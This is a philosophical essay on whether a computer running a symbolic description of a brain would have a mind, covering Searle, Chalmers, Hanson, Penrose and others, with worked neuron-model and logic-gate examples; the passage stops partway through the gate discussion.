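# From brain description to mind replication: description, interpretation, simulation and replication told apart

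## The argument from brain description to mind, step by step

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the mid-twentieth century about whether a computer could have a mind in the sense that a person does. One argument that it could starts from the brain. Brains produce minds, and brains are physical systems. Scientists can describe in symbols how a physical system works, and a computer is a device for following symbols. The conclusion is that a computer following the right symbols would have the mind that goes with the brain. People who hope to copy a particular brain into software (whole brain emulation, or "mind uploading") often rely on some version of this argument, as do people who only want to show that artificial minds are possible in principle.

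As numbered steps it looks like this:

1. Processes in the brain produce mental states.
2. Scientists can, at least in principle, describe those processes in symbols.
3. A computer can run whatever scientists can describe in this way.
4. So a computer that runs the description has the mental states.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3, even though those steps are easy to believe. We can see this if we replace "mental states" with "heat". Processes in the brain produce heat, scientists can describe those processes in symbols, and a computer can run the description. Nobody would conclude that the computer has the brain's temperature of about 37 degrees, because the computer's temperature depends on its own current and fan, not on the temperature in the model. But if we replace the brain with a pocket calculator and mental states with sums, the conclusion is true, since a computer that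 runs a full description of the calculator does arrive at the calculator's sums. Both arguments have the same form, so whether it succeeds for minds depends on whether mental states are more like heat or more like sums, which steps 1 to 3 don't establish.

### Programs, Turing machines and two senses of "mind"

A program is a list of instructions, each of which gives a condition and an action to take when the condition holds. Alan Turing made the idea exact in the 1930s with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a stock of internal states. Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, writes such a machine as T = (S, Γ, δ). S is the set of internal states and Γ the set of symbols that may stand on the tape. δ is a table: for each pairing of a state with a symbol under the head, it gives the next state (or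 a halt), the symbol to write, and a move of one square left or right. A machine with a single state s and two table entries will do as an example:

δ(s, 1) = (s, 1, Right)

δ(s, blank) = (halt, 1, Right)

If the head starts on the leftmost of three 1s, it moves right across all of them, writes a fourth 1 on the first blank square and stops. Anyone who reads a row of 1s as a number will see that the machine has added one to three, although there is nothing about numbers in the table.

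Some Turing machines are universal. A universal machine takes a program P and an ordinary input x on its tape, and gives the same output for x as the machine that P describes. On Yee's account, programs are descriptions of machines, and a desktop computer is a physical version of the universal machine, apart from its limited memory. Much of Step 3's plausibility comes from the existence of universal machines and from the Church-Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure made up of exact steps.

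Functionalism is the view in philosophy of mind that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role: what causes it, which other states it causes, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, the material matters only so far as it can fill that role, much as a pump of plastic and metal can do the work of a heart. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind or an experience. Someone could accept functionalism but doubt computational functionalism, for instance because they think the causal role of pain includes effects of brain chemistry that no program has.

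"Mind" may mean at least two things here. One is intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, illustrates the sceptic's complaint with multiplication. A computer gets 63 from 7 × 9, but a person who does the same calculation also knows what numbers are and what 63 means. The other is phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being, for example when it tastes coffee or burns a finger. A computer could conceivably have states that are about numbers without being conscious in this sense, so an argument could establish that it has beliefs without establishing that it feels pain.

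### Describing, interpreting, simulating, replicating

John Searle began *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, by separating three questions that the numbered argument conflates: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a computer program, and whether a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain.

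Searle thinks a computer can obviously simulate the brain, because it can simulate anything that someone can characterise precisely enough as a set of steps, including the New York stock market or the pattern of airline flights over Latin America. He thinks it equally obvious that the mind is not a program, because a program consists of formal rules and a mind has contents (he had argued for this earlier with his Chinese Room thought experiment). In his view, nobody could discover whether the brain is a digital computer, because a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to somebody who assigns it that role. He uses "Strong AI" for the view that having a mind is nothing more than having a program, "Weak AI" for the view that computers can simulate brain and mental processes, and "Cognitivism" for the view that the brain is a digital computer. Searle's answers may all be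 wrong, but he can consistently give a different one to each question. This is a warning sign for the argument from brain description, which treats the three as a single question.

A pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 can illustrate the four relations behind the questions. Describing the calculator means producing symbols that are true or false of it, such as a circuit diagram on paper, which does no adding itself. Interpreting it means assigning something to its states. An engineer may count one voltage as a 1 and another as a 0 (labelling), and a shopper may take the digits on the display to be about twelve apples (giving meaning). Simulating it means running a second physical process, say on a laptop, whose states someone reads as standing for the calculator's successive states, including its voltages and its draining battery. Replicating it means having a second system with the very property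 in question.

Whether the laptop replicates the calculator depends on the property in question. The laptop produces 12, so there is a good case that it replicates the sum. It does not replicate the battery level, since the laptop may be fully charged while the calculator in the model runs flat. Yee discusses the same pair of machines and is stricter about the sum. The calculator embodies a method of adding, and its "program" could not be removed without losing the machine. The general-purpose computer embodies only a method of following rules, and in his view it cannot itself add. It brings into being a second machine, which the program describes, and this second machine does the adding. He regards both computations as equally real. If he is right, step 4 is loosely worded even on its most favourable reading, because any mental states would belong to the machine the program describes and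 not to "the computer".

The gap before step 4 now has a definite shape. Steps 2 and 3 provide a description and a machine that someone can read as running it, while the conclusion is a claim of replication. To get there the argument needs two premises that its proponents usually leave unstated:

(A) The realisation premise: the machine really runs those symbols, whoever looks at it and however they choose to read it.

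(B) The transfer premise: a running model of the processes that produce mental states has those mental states too.

With both premises added, the argument is valid. A computer can run a description of the brain processes. The realisation premise says that running it is a fact about the computer, and the transfer premise says that the computer then has whatever mental states the brain processes produce. Without the realisation premise, a computer might be in pain under one reading of its voltages and not under another, which hardly anyone would accept. Without the transfer premise, mental states might be like heat, in that simulating a fire doesn't produce the fire's heat.

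Models do not generally have the properties of what they model, as the heat and battery examples show, so the transfer premise has to rest on something particular to mental states. Computational functionalism is the obvious candidate. A critic might object that anyone who grants the transfer premise has granted nearly the whole conclusion. That seems correct, and it means that most of the disagreement is about a premise that the usual version of the argument omits.

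### The argument in print

Yee begins his paper with the proponents' case, which is close to the bare numbered argument. They argue that any sufficiently complete scientific theory of the mind, such as one that relates neurological processes to psychological ones, would be computable, so with enough understanding people could in principle build computers with real minds. The passage contains steps 2 and 3 but neither of the missing premises. A computable theory is one whose consequences a computer can work out. Astronomers have long had computable theories of the planets, and no one expects a computer running one to contain planets.

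Yee's own, more careful thesis is that mind is a computation that a Turing machine can produce, exactly as it can produce addition. This thesis assumes that mental states are like sums, so it openly states the transfer premise, and he acknowledges that the failure of the best-known objections would not establish it. He gives less attention to the realisation premise. He writes that each computation in a machine corresponds to a particular mathematical or logical description of the physical system, but he leaves open what would stop someone from finding as many computations in the machine as they liked.

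In a single sentence, Dyer defines computationalism as the position that "Mind, Life, and even Matter are entirely describable in terms of computations" and judges it adequate to the task of "realizing intentionality" in brains and machines. The sentence thus moves from describing a mind to having one. The definition is too broad to support that step. It covers a kettle's heat as well as the thought of a kettle, so it cannot explain why running the description should produce the thought but not the heat.

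Dyer does have arguments that bear on the transfer premise. He imagines replacing every component of a calculator's adding circuit with a person on a football field. A raised hand is a 1 and a lowered hand a 0, and each person follows a local rule, such as raising a hand a set number of seconds after the person in front does. Nobody on the field knows what the arrangement is for, yet together they add two binary numbers. He then extends the case to billions of people who play the parts of neurons in the brain region that does addition. The argument is convincing about addition, but a case about sums cannot establish whether people standing in for a burn victim's neurons would together produce pain.

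For intentionality, Dyer imagines a program, COUNT, with a network of linked records about numbers, a memory of its past counting and enough English to reply when someone asks what it thinks of the number 63. Dyer expects that as COUNT's concepts came closer to ours, people would be less and less inclined to say that it does not know what it is doing. People's inclinations are weak evidence about whether COUNT has intentionality. His challenge to the sceptic is harder to dismiss: if knowing what one is doing requires more than records that refer to other records and a lot of automatic machinery, the sceptic should specify what else it requires.

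Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a book about a future society of brain emulations, starts from what brains are for rather than from whether they can be described. *Signal Mappers Decouple*, his post on the blog Overcoming Bias, defines a signal processor as a system designed to maintain an intended relation between particular inputs and outputs. Such a system has vastly more physical degrees of freedom than its signals use, so it works only if its design keeps the signals largely independent of everything else. Evolution designed brains to process signals in this sense. Hanson concludes that to emulate a brain, it is enough to find the relevant signals and how each part maps inputs to outputs. A device that reproduces those mappings accurately enough will reproduce the function. About 200,000 people had artificial ears when he wrote, and none of those devices simulates ear tissue.

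Hanson was answering the writer Tim Lee, who had objected that one computer can emulate another only because a human designer specified which details matter. No designer did this for the brain, so Lee thought small errors in a model of it would grow as they do in weather forecasts. Hanson replied that natural selection specified which details matter in brains, but not in the weather. A reader responding to a later post on Overcoming Bias doubted that selection works so neatly. The reader argued that brains do more than process signals and that evolution builds on what already exists, so the processing may depend on physical impurities that a clean model would omit.

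Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, raised a different objection. On Econlib (2012), he summarized the reasoning as follows: the mind is a computer, computers' data can be uploaded to another computer, therefore the mind can be uploaded. He compared this to arguing that cars are mechanical horses, horses eat oats, therefore cars eat oats. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he meant literally that the mind is a computer, and that standard theories of minds and of hardware treat the mind as a signal processing system. Caplan responded, again on Econlib (2012), that Hanson had admitted to him in conversation to using "signal processor" so broadly that a rock is one. If everything is a signal processor, we can't conclude anything substantial about the mind from the fact that it is one too.

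The rejoinder would be decisive against a definition that broad, but Hanson's published definition is narrower. It requires design for an input-output relation, and he uses it expressly to exclude the weather. Hanson therefore has the stronger argument about whether a machine could reproduce the brain's signal processing, provided that brains are built the way he thinks. His argument also partly supports the realisation premise, since it looks for computational structure in how the parts of a brain causally depend on one another, not in how an observer interprets them. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he is less guarded and speaks of porting "the software in a specific human brain" to new hardware, which presupposes that the brain is already running software.

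But the argument stops at reproducing a function. In an older essay, which a reader quotes beneath Caplan's first post on Econlib, Hanson concluded only that the computer would "act" just like the original brain. His main claim in *Signal Mappers Decouple* is economic, that emulations could replace human workers in most jobs even if they performed no better than people on mild drugs. Neither claim requires an emulation to feel anything. Caplan returned to the point on Econlib (2016) when he reviewed *The Age of Em*, a book in which Hanson sets aside whether an emulation is conscious. Caplan charged that Hanson assumes an answer anyway, because he calls the emulations his readers' "descendants" and gives biological humans very little space. The charge seems logically fair to me. An economic forecast can leave out consciousness, but it then gives no reason to regard emulations as anyone's descendants.

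The word "emulation" can itself hide the step from simulating to replicating. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes researchers whose aim was to "emulate, or replicate" all the biological processes of a human brain on a computer, as though these were one task. David Chalmers gives the word an exact sense. For Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, to emulate a system is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of its behaviour. Behaviour is the only thing that this definition requires the second system to share with the first. His emulation argument goes as follows:

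(i) The human brain is a machine.

(ii) Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.

(iii) If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

(iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts and their interactions are governed by laws. "AI" means artificial intelligence of at least average human level, and defeaters are things like disasters or a decision not to build it. Premise (ii) is about emulating the machine, so a description of the brain alone would not satisfy it. For this argument, Chalmers also defines intelligence in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means physical outputs. That makes (iii) true more or less by definition. It also means the argument needs neither missing premise, because a machine's physical outputs are the same however its states are interpreted, and the conclusion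 makes no claim about inner experience.

The drawback is that (iv) is a weaker conclusion than step 4. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, says that perhaps the most debated premise is that an emulation could be conscious, or else that consciousness is not fundamental to human intelligence. Neither claim appears in (i) to (iv).

Chalmers makes a separate argument about consciousness later in the same paper. He contrasts biological theorists, who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, with functionalists, who hold that a system of any material can be conscious if its causal organisation is right. He sides with the functionalists, arguing that consciousness is an organisational invariant, a property shared by any two systems with the same pattern of causal organisation. He notes that being a computer is such a property, while being wet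 is not. If consciousness is also an organisational invariant, the transfer premise holds for any model that has the brain's causal organisation, which is a stricter requirement than matching the brain's outputs. Chalmers assumes here that a computer can reproduce the input-output behaviour of the brain's components, and he grants that if some neurons work in a noncomputable way, no program could give a machine that organisation.

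## What a symbolic description of a brain is, and whether a complete one exists

Step 2 of the argument is that scientists can, at least in principle, describe in symbols the brain processes that produce mental states. This sounds harmless because so little can count as a description. Even "this brain weighs 1.4 kilograms" is one, though it is partial and true of many brains. A description can also be coarse, like a diagram with one dot for each brain region. It need not change when the brain changes or cause anything that the brain causes. It also need not be something a computer could run, since no computer can work out what a brain will do next from, for example, its weight.

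Step 3 therefore needs more than step 2 literally provides, namely a description that includes whatever matters for mental states and from which a computer can calculate how the brain goes from one state to the next. Whether such a description of the brain exists depends partly on mathematics and partly on unsettled facts about physics and neurons.

### One neuron, worked through

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. If incoming current raises the voltage far enough, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse, a spike, which affects other cells. The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest mathematical descriptions of this behaviour, and modellers of the fruit fly's brain have used it for whole networks. Its equation is:

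τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V is the voltage and dV/dt is its rate of change. V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to without input. I is the input current and R is the membrane's resistance, so RI is how far a steady input would eventually push the voltage above rest. The time constant τ sets how quickly this happens. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back more strongly the further it is above rest. The equation does not produce spikes, so modellers add a rule that when V reaches a threshold, the cell counts as having fired and V returns to V_rest.

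Let V_rest be −70 millivolts (mV), the threshold −55 mV, τ 10 milliseconds (ms) and RI 20 mV, and let the cell start at rest. At first there is no leak, so the right-hand side is 20 mV, and dividing by τ gives a rise of 2 mV per ms. If we treat that rate as constant for 1 ms, the voltage reaches −68 mV. The leak term is now −2 mV, so the voltage rises by 1.8 mV in the next step, to −66.2 mV. The step after that brings it to −64.58 mV. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to −50 mV, where the voltage would settle if there were no threshold.

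The equation also has an exact solution, V(t) = −50 − 20e^(−t/10), with t in milliseconds. The two methods compare as follows:

| Time (ms) | Voltage by 1 ms steps (mV) | Voltage by exact solution (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | −70 |
| 1 | −68 | −68.10 |
| 2 | −66.2 | −66.37 |
| 3 | −64.58 | −64.82 |
| 13 | −55.08 | −55.45 |
| 14 | −54.58 | −54.93 |

The stepped calculation first exceeds the threshold at step 14. The exact solution crosses it when e^(−t/10) equals 1/4, at 10 ln 4, or about 13.9 ms. This small gap adds up over many spikes. If the voltage returns to rest immediately after each spike, the exact solution gives 72 spikes in the first second and the stepped calculation gives 71. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more arithmetic.

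The equation, the table and the cell are three different things. The equation is a general claim about any cell with these properties. The table is a list of numbers that a person with a pencil could work out from the equation in a few minutes. It contains the entry −54.58 mV, but nothing on the page has that voltage. The cell is a bag of salty fluid with charged atoms crossing its membrane. An arithmetic mistake in row 7 would make the table wrong, but the equation would be just as true of the cell. A drug that made the membrane leakier would make the equation, with these numbers, false of the cell, but the arithmetic in the table would still be correct.

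### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

For this model neuron, step 2 holds in the sense that step 3 needs, since a computer can calculate the voltages to any accuracy we like. People who think the same must be true of the whole brain often appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, but the rough version of it, about any procedure made up of exact steps, is too loose. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives a careful version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. It concerns what logicians call effective methods, which have a finite number of exact instructions and give their result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry out such a method with only paper and pencil, and would need no insight or ingenuity. When Turing and Alonzo Church put forward their versions in 1936, "computers" were people who did this for a living. The thesis is that a Turing machine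 can calculate whatever such a person can.

Few logicians doubt the Church-Turing thesis. A Turing machine can carry out every effective method they have examined, and several independent attempts to define "effective method" exactly have all yielded the same class of functions. But this is evidence about human calculation by rote, and we can't infer from it what brains, or even machines, can do.

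The halting function shows that an exact description of a function may not enable a Turing machine to compute it. Suppose we number all the Turing machines and define H(x, y) as 1 if machine x eventually stops when started on the number y, and 0 if it runs forever. This defines H exactly, yet no Turing machine can compute all its values. If one could, we could use it to build a Turing machine D that takes a number x, works out H(x, x), then runs forever if the answer is 1 and stops if it is 0. D would have a number too, d. Started on d, D would stop exactly when H(d, d) is 0, which means exactly when D does not stop on d. This is a contradiction, so no Turing machine can compute H.

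If some process in the brain followed a function like H, scientists could write down its law, but no program could reproduce the process. Copeland gives the name "simulation thesis" to the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any process that has a mathematical description. Neither Church nor Turing proved this, and the Church-Turing thesis does not imply it.

Searle's argument that computers can simulate the brain rests on something very close to the simulation thesis. He called it "Church's thesis" and wrote that his conclusion "follows trivially" from it. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, calls this kind of reasoning the Church-Turing fallacy and finds it in Searle's opponents too, including Paul and Patricia Churchland. His counterexample is the O-machine from Turing's doctoral thesis. It is a Turing machine with at least one extra basic operation,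 an "oracle", that returns the values of a function such as H. Turing did not explain how an oracle might work. An O-machine follows a finite program step by step, so on Searle's version of the thesis a Turing machine could simulate it, but the proof about H rules that out.

Copeland is right about the thesis, and Searle can't defend his argument by replying that nobody has built an O-machine, because he claimed that his conclusion followed from logic alone. But his conclusion is easier to defend than his argument. He asked only whether a computer could simulate the brain under *some* description. It surely could, because a computer can store and print any finite table of rounded voltages, which we know without relying on Church or Turing. The argument from brain description needs a more demanding description, one that includes whatever in the brain produces minds.

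Copeland holds that a Turing machine can simulate an organ exactly if effectively calculable functions completely describe the organ's inner workings and its input is computable too. He thinks it is an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need other functions. It is still reasonable to expect that the brain has a computable description. The equations that modellers now use for neurons are computable (they run them on computers), and although physicists and logicians have speculated for decades about physical processes that no Turing machine could simulate, nobody has shown that one exists. But whether the brain has such a description depends on physics and can't be proved by logic alone.

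### Penrose's case against a computable brain

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, has made the opposite bet. In his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he distinguished four positions on computation and awareness:

- **A:** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- **B:** Awareness comes from the brain's physical action. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not thereby be aware.
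- **C:** Awareness comes from the brain's physical action, and no computer could properly simulate even the action.
- **D:** Neither physics nor computation nor any other science can explain awareness.

Position A is computational functionalism about consciousness, B is close to Searle's view, and Penrose holds C. Supporters of A and B disagree only about the transfer premise, so they can agree about everything in steps 2 and 3.

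His reason comes from mathematics, and one version of it resembles the proof about H. Suppose that everything mathematicians do to establish that certain computations never stop amounts to a single procedure, P, which is sound, meaning it is never wrong. Given two numbers, q and n, P stops only when it has established that machine q runs forever on n. If we always give P the same number twice, it works like a machine with a single input, so it is one of the numbered Turing machines, say machine k. Running P on (k, k) is then the same as running machine k on k. If that computation stopped, P would have correctly established that the same computation never stops, which is a contradiction. So machine k runs forever on k. We have now worked this out, but P can never establish it. Penrose infers that mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by using any algorithm that they could know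 to be sound. Since mathematicians understand things with their brains, he thinks that something in the physics of the brain must be beyond computation.

The main reply is that the argument depends on our *knowing* that P is never wrong. Without that knowledge we cannot conclude that machine k runs forever. Hilary Putnam objected in a review of the book that the brain might follow a program too complicated for anyone to understand, let alone check. The program might also make mistakes, as even careful mathematicians do. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms he took to be truths of logic, and Bertrand Russell then derived a contradiction from them. Penrose may be right that people do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm, but a computable brain could use one that is unsound or that nobody can verify, so his conclusion about physics does not follow.

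Copeland also worries that the argument proves too much. Penrose accepted that it applies almost unchanged to O-machines. It would show that mathematicians do not rely on any knowably sound procedure of a machine with an oracle for H, or of a machine with an oracle for the halting of *those* machines, and so on without end. Penrose admitted that this was alarming and suggested that the physics of the mind might differ from all these machines without being more powerful than them, but he did not develop the idea.

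Position C would defeat the argument from brain description by refuting step 3, because no computer could run the description. It would not refute step 2 as people usually word it, since physicists who found a noncomputable theory of the brain could presumably write it down in symbols like any other theory. So if "describe" covers any exact mathematics, step 2 is fairly safe but step 3 may be false. Limiting the word to computable mathematics makes step 3 safe, but step 2 then assumes, without proof, that the physics of the brain is computable.

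### Continuous quantities and small differences

Even if the laws are computable, a description may not be exact. The voltage in the neuron model can take any value on a continuous scale. Turing called a number computable if a machine can generate its digits one after another. The number 10 ln 4 is computable because, although its digits, 13.8629..., never end, a program can produce as many as anyone wants. Most numbers on the scale are not computable. We can list all the programs, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that nobody can list all the real numbers, so there are far more numbers than programs to generate them. If a cell's voltage were exactly equal to an uncomputable number, no program could produce all of its digits. The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that Robin Gandy similarly excluded "essentially analogue machines"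 from his claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can.

So it would be unreasonable to demand a description that includes every digit. Copeland calls a simulation of a process perfect if it can give the process's states to any desired number of decimal places, at times as close together as anyone likes. Exactness in this sense means that the approximation can be improved without limit.

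How much the later digits matter depends on the system. In the model neuron, they usually matter very little, because the leak pulls all voltages towards the same level and so shrinks an error in the starting voltage by almost two thirds every 10 ms. Near the threshold, however, a tiny difference can determine whether the cell fires. It fires after about 73 ms if RI is 15.01 mV, but never fires if RI is 14.99 mV. In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small differences typically keep growing. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity itself after twenty steps, and measuring the starting state to one more decimal place extends the prediction by only three or four steps. If brains are like this, nobody will ever measure one well enough to predict in detail what it will do next week.

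This is a problem for some uses of step 2 and not for others. If I want a computer to predict what a particular woman will say next Tuesday, I may need digits that I can't get. If I only want to show that a computer could have a mind, it should be enough for the simulated brain to do what a brain *might* have done. Heat makes the molecules in real brains jostle at random, so two physical copies of one brain would soon diverge too, and we wouldn't conclude that either had no mind. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, dismisses worries about noise and continuous quantities because algorithms can include both. Some statistical algorithms depend on random numbers, and Newton's method for solving equations works with continuous quantities. That seems a good answer to the general worry, since it shows that a program can approximate a noisy,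 continuous process, though not that it can match one digit for digit.

Ari Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, asks how accurate a copy of a computer's processor would have to be. If it performed its operations correctly 99.9 percent of the time, a program that executed a billion instructions would run into about a million errors. Brains must tolerate errors better than that, since a fever or a strong coffee affects vast numbers of neurons and the person goes on thinking. But if every simulated neuron had a threshold half a millivolt too low, the errors would all go in the same direction and would not cancel out, which makes them harder to dismiss than random errors. Schulman also points out that an engineer can look up what a processor is supposed to do, but nobody designed the neuron, so scientists can only infer its specification from observation and can never be completely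 sure of it.

### Which level of description would do

Euan McLean's *Is the mind a program?* separates two claims that computational functionalists might make. The "theoretical" claim is that a simulation of arbitrarily high fidelity, atom by atom if necessary, would be conscious. The "practical" claim is that a coarse-grained simulation, running at normal speed on a computer that fits on the surface of the Earth, would produce the same conscious experience as the brain. McLean estimates that such a computer could not come close to simulating a brain's atoms or molecules, so the practical claim depends on whether a simpler level of description is enough.

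He sets three conditions for a suitable level of description. It must be simple enough to run, it must encode every detail of the brain's conscious experience, and it must be causally closed, which means that we can predict its later states from its earlier ones without using any lower-level details. To put the last condition in symbols, let s be the full physical state of a brain, let s′ be the state that follows it, and let α be a rule that turns any full state into a coarse one by discarding details. A program f simulates the brain at that level if f(α(s)) = α(s′) for every state s. This can hold only if any two brain states that look the same at the coarse level are followed by states that also look the same there. Otherwise f would have to give two different outputs for the same input.

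The model neuron fails this test if we keep only its voltage. Suppose two real cells at −60 mV receive the same strong input. One fired a millisecond ago and cannot fire again yet, because the channels in its membrane have not recovered. The other has been quiet and fires at once. The cells had the same coarse state but behaved differently. A modeller can fix this by adding a variable for recovery, but the channels also depend on other things, such as temperature and local chemistry. McLean worries that modellers will have to keep adding variables, and that by the time the description is closed it will no longer be simple.

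He gives three reasons to expect this. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines and one machine can run many programs, but brains never needed that separation because each runs only one mind. The separation also wastes energy. McLean reports that chips with a tighter, more brain-like fit between hardware and software can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. Finally, natural selection adds features by modifying what is already there, so the parts come to depend on one another.

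McLean's main empirical example is ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. Drawing on work by the philosopher Rosa Cao, he counts four ways changes in ATP could affect neuron firing. For example, ATP carries signals between cells, and outside the cells it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes people sleepy. How ATP spreads depends in turn on other physical details. McLean concludes that the brain has no clean split between software and hardware, and that the practical claim is probably wrong.

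Readers asked McLean how much closure he required. One pointed out that a laptop isn't perfectly closed either, since his own had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour and that no abstract model would include. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees. Another reader suggested that ATP might only add noise, which the brain has enough redundancy to absorb. McLean answered that there are so many mechanisms of this kind that at least one of them probably matters. But one mechanism that matters may require only one more variable per cell, which a computer can handle. His conclusion requires many mechanisms to matter in such fine detail that averages can't replace them, and a list of possible influences doesn't establish this. He argues only against the claim that a simulation would have *the same* experience as a particular brain, and expressly leaves open whether a rougher simulation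 would have some experience of its own.

Schulman had earlier reached a similar view of the brain, which he calls a "tangled hierarchy". He finds it telling that researchers trying to build a mind kept choosing lower levels to copy, from the rules of reasoning in the 1950s down to the neuron. But he also notes that the mind persists while the brain constantly replaces its particles, which favours the other side. At least some of the physical detail must therefore be irrelevant, and the dispute is about how much.

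Byrnes agrees that it is pointless to look for software and hardware in the brain, but he thinks the brain still runs an algorithm. He compares it to a mechanical adding machine, which runs the algorithm for binary addition even though looking for software and hardware in it is just as pointless. The brain's algorithm, in his view, is far more complicated, and science has yet to discover it. If he is right, the lack of a clean split between software and hardware is not evidence against a computable description of the brain.

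To show that this is a substantive claim, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Around 0.2 percent of the neurons in the human central nervous system deal directly with physical input and output, such as detecting light or making muscles contract. Suppose we removed the other 99.8 percent and connected the remainder by radio to a fast enough computer with the right program. He claims that the person would be just as competent as before, and just as likely to survive and reproduce. A computer could not replace a spleen or a kidney in this way, since it cannot do physical tasks such as concentrating urine.

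The comparison with the spleen explains well what is special about the brain: most of what it does for the rest of the body, it does by sending signals. But the comparison is not independent evidence that the right program exists, since Byrnes has to assume that the surgery would work. He cites the Church-Turing thesis in support, but the thesis doesn't establish that such a program exists. When a reader asked what he meant by an algorithm, he defined it as an information-processing task that a Turing machine could do. By that definition, a computer can trivially run any algorithm, and the difficulty is in showing that what the brain does is an algorithm.

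McLean and Byrnes contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Byrnes is discussing what is possible in principle and judges success by competence and reproduction, while McLean is discussing computers that could fit on the Earth and judges success by sameness of experience. Both could be right if a feasible program could do the brain's job but its experience differed from the original's because of the chemistry it left out. Step 2 claims only that scientists could do something in principle, so Byrnes's standard of feasibility is the relevant one, and McLean's doubts about computing resources don't affect the claim. Those doubts do matter a great deal to anyone who wants to upload a mind.

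A description can also fit a system's behaviour without explaining how the system works. Searle remarked that a word processor simulates a typewriter better than any program of the time simulated a brain, yet nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing software. Similarly, a program that passed Byrnes's test might match a person's behaviour but describe very different inner processes. If mental states depend on those processes, the program would not provide the description promised in step 2.

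### What follows if we grant step 2

Suppose, then, that the brain has a computable description at some level that is closed enough and includes whatever matters for mental states. Given a good enough description of a brain at one moment, a computer could work out a description of a state the brain might be in a moment later, and repeat this indefinitely. With a suitable body attached, this would probably be enough for human-level intelligence, if we define intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does in his emulation argument.

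It would not be enough for step 4. A person with pencil and paper can do anything a Turing machine can, so a clerk with enough time and notebooks could write out the same series of descriptions. One of the entries might correctly describe a brain in pain. To conclude that there was pain anywhere in the clerk's office, we would still need the transfer premise. To conclude the same about a computer, we would also need the realisation premise, that the machine really runs the description.

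## Whether physics settles which program a system runs

Whether a computer runs a description of a brain depends on what it takes for any physical thing to run a program. A laptop contains voltages but no 1s and 0s, so somebody has to decide which voltages count as which symbols. This is interpretation in the labelling sense, which leaves open what the symbols are about, if anything. If people could choose the labels freely, the program a laptop was running would depend on who was looking at it, which would cast doubt on the realisation premise.

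### The simple mapping account

Hilary Putnam proposed one of the earliest accounts of running a program in the 1960s, and philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets it out, a physical system performs a computation if two conditions hold:

(i) There is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation.

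(ii) If the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps onto s1, it next enters a physical state that maps onto s2.

Many physical states may map onto the same computational state, as when a whole range of voltages counts as a 1.

These conditions are easy to meet. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101. A circuit that keeps reversing its own output goes through the same sequence, so on the simple mapping account the rock has performed that circuit's computation.

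A mapping assumes nothing about what a computer is made of or what it is for, so a system can count as a computer even if hardly anyone would want to use it as one. Scientists still define computation with mappings. For example, Wolpert and Korbel (2026), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define the computation that a changing system performs in terms of maps between how the system evolves and how an abstract machine evolves.

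### One gate, two functions

The choice of labels makes a difference even for a component that everyone agrees is part of a computer. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. It works with a low range of voltages, 0.2 to 0.7 volts (V), and a high range, 1.0 to 1.5 V:

| Input 1 (V) | Input 2 (V) | Output (V) |
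|---|---|---|
| low (0.2–0.7) | low (0.2–0.7) | low (0.2–0.7) |
| low (0.2–0.7) | high (1.0–1.5) | low (0.2–0.7) |
| high (1.0–1.5) | low (0.2–0.7) | low (0.2–0.7) |
| high (1.0–1.5) | high (1.0–1.5) | high (1.0–1.5) |

The output is high only when both inputs are high. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the gate computes AND, the function that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
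|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If high counts as 0 and low as 1, the same four rows of voltages become the table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

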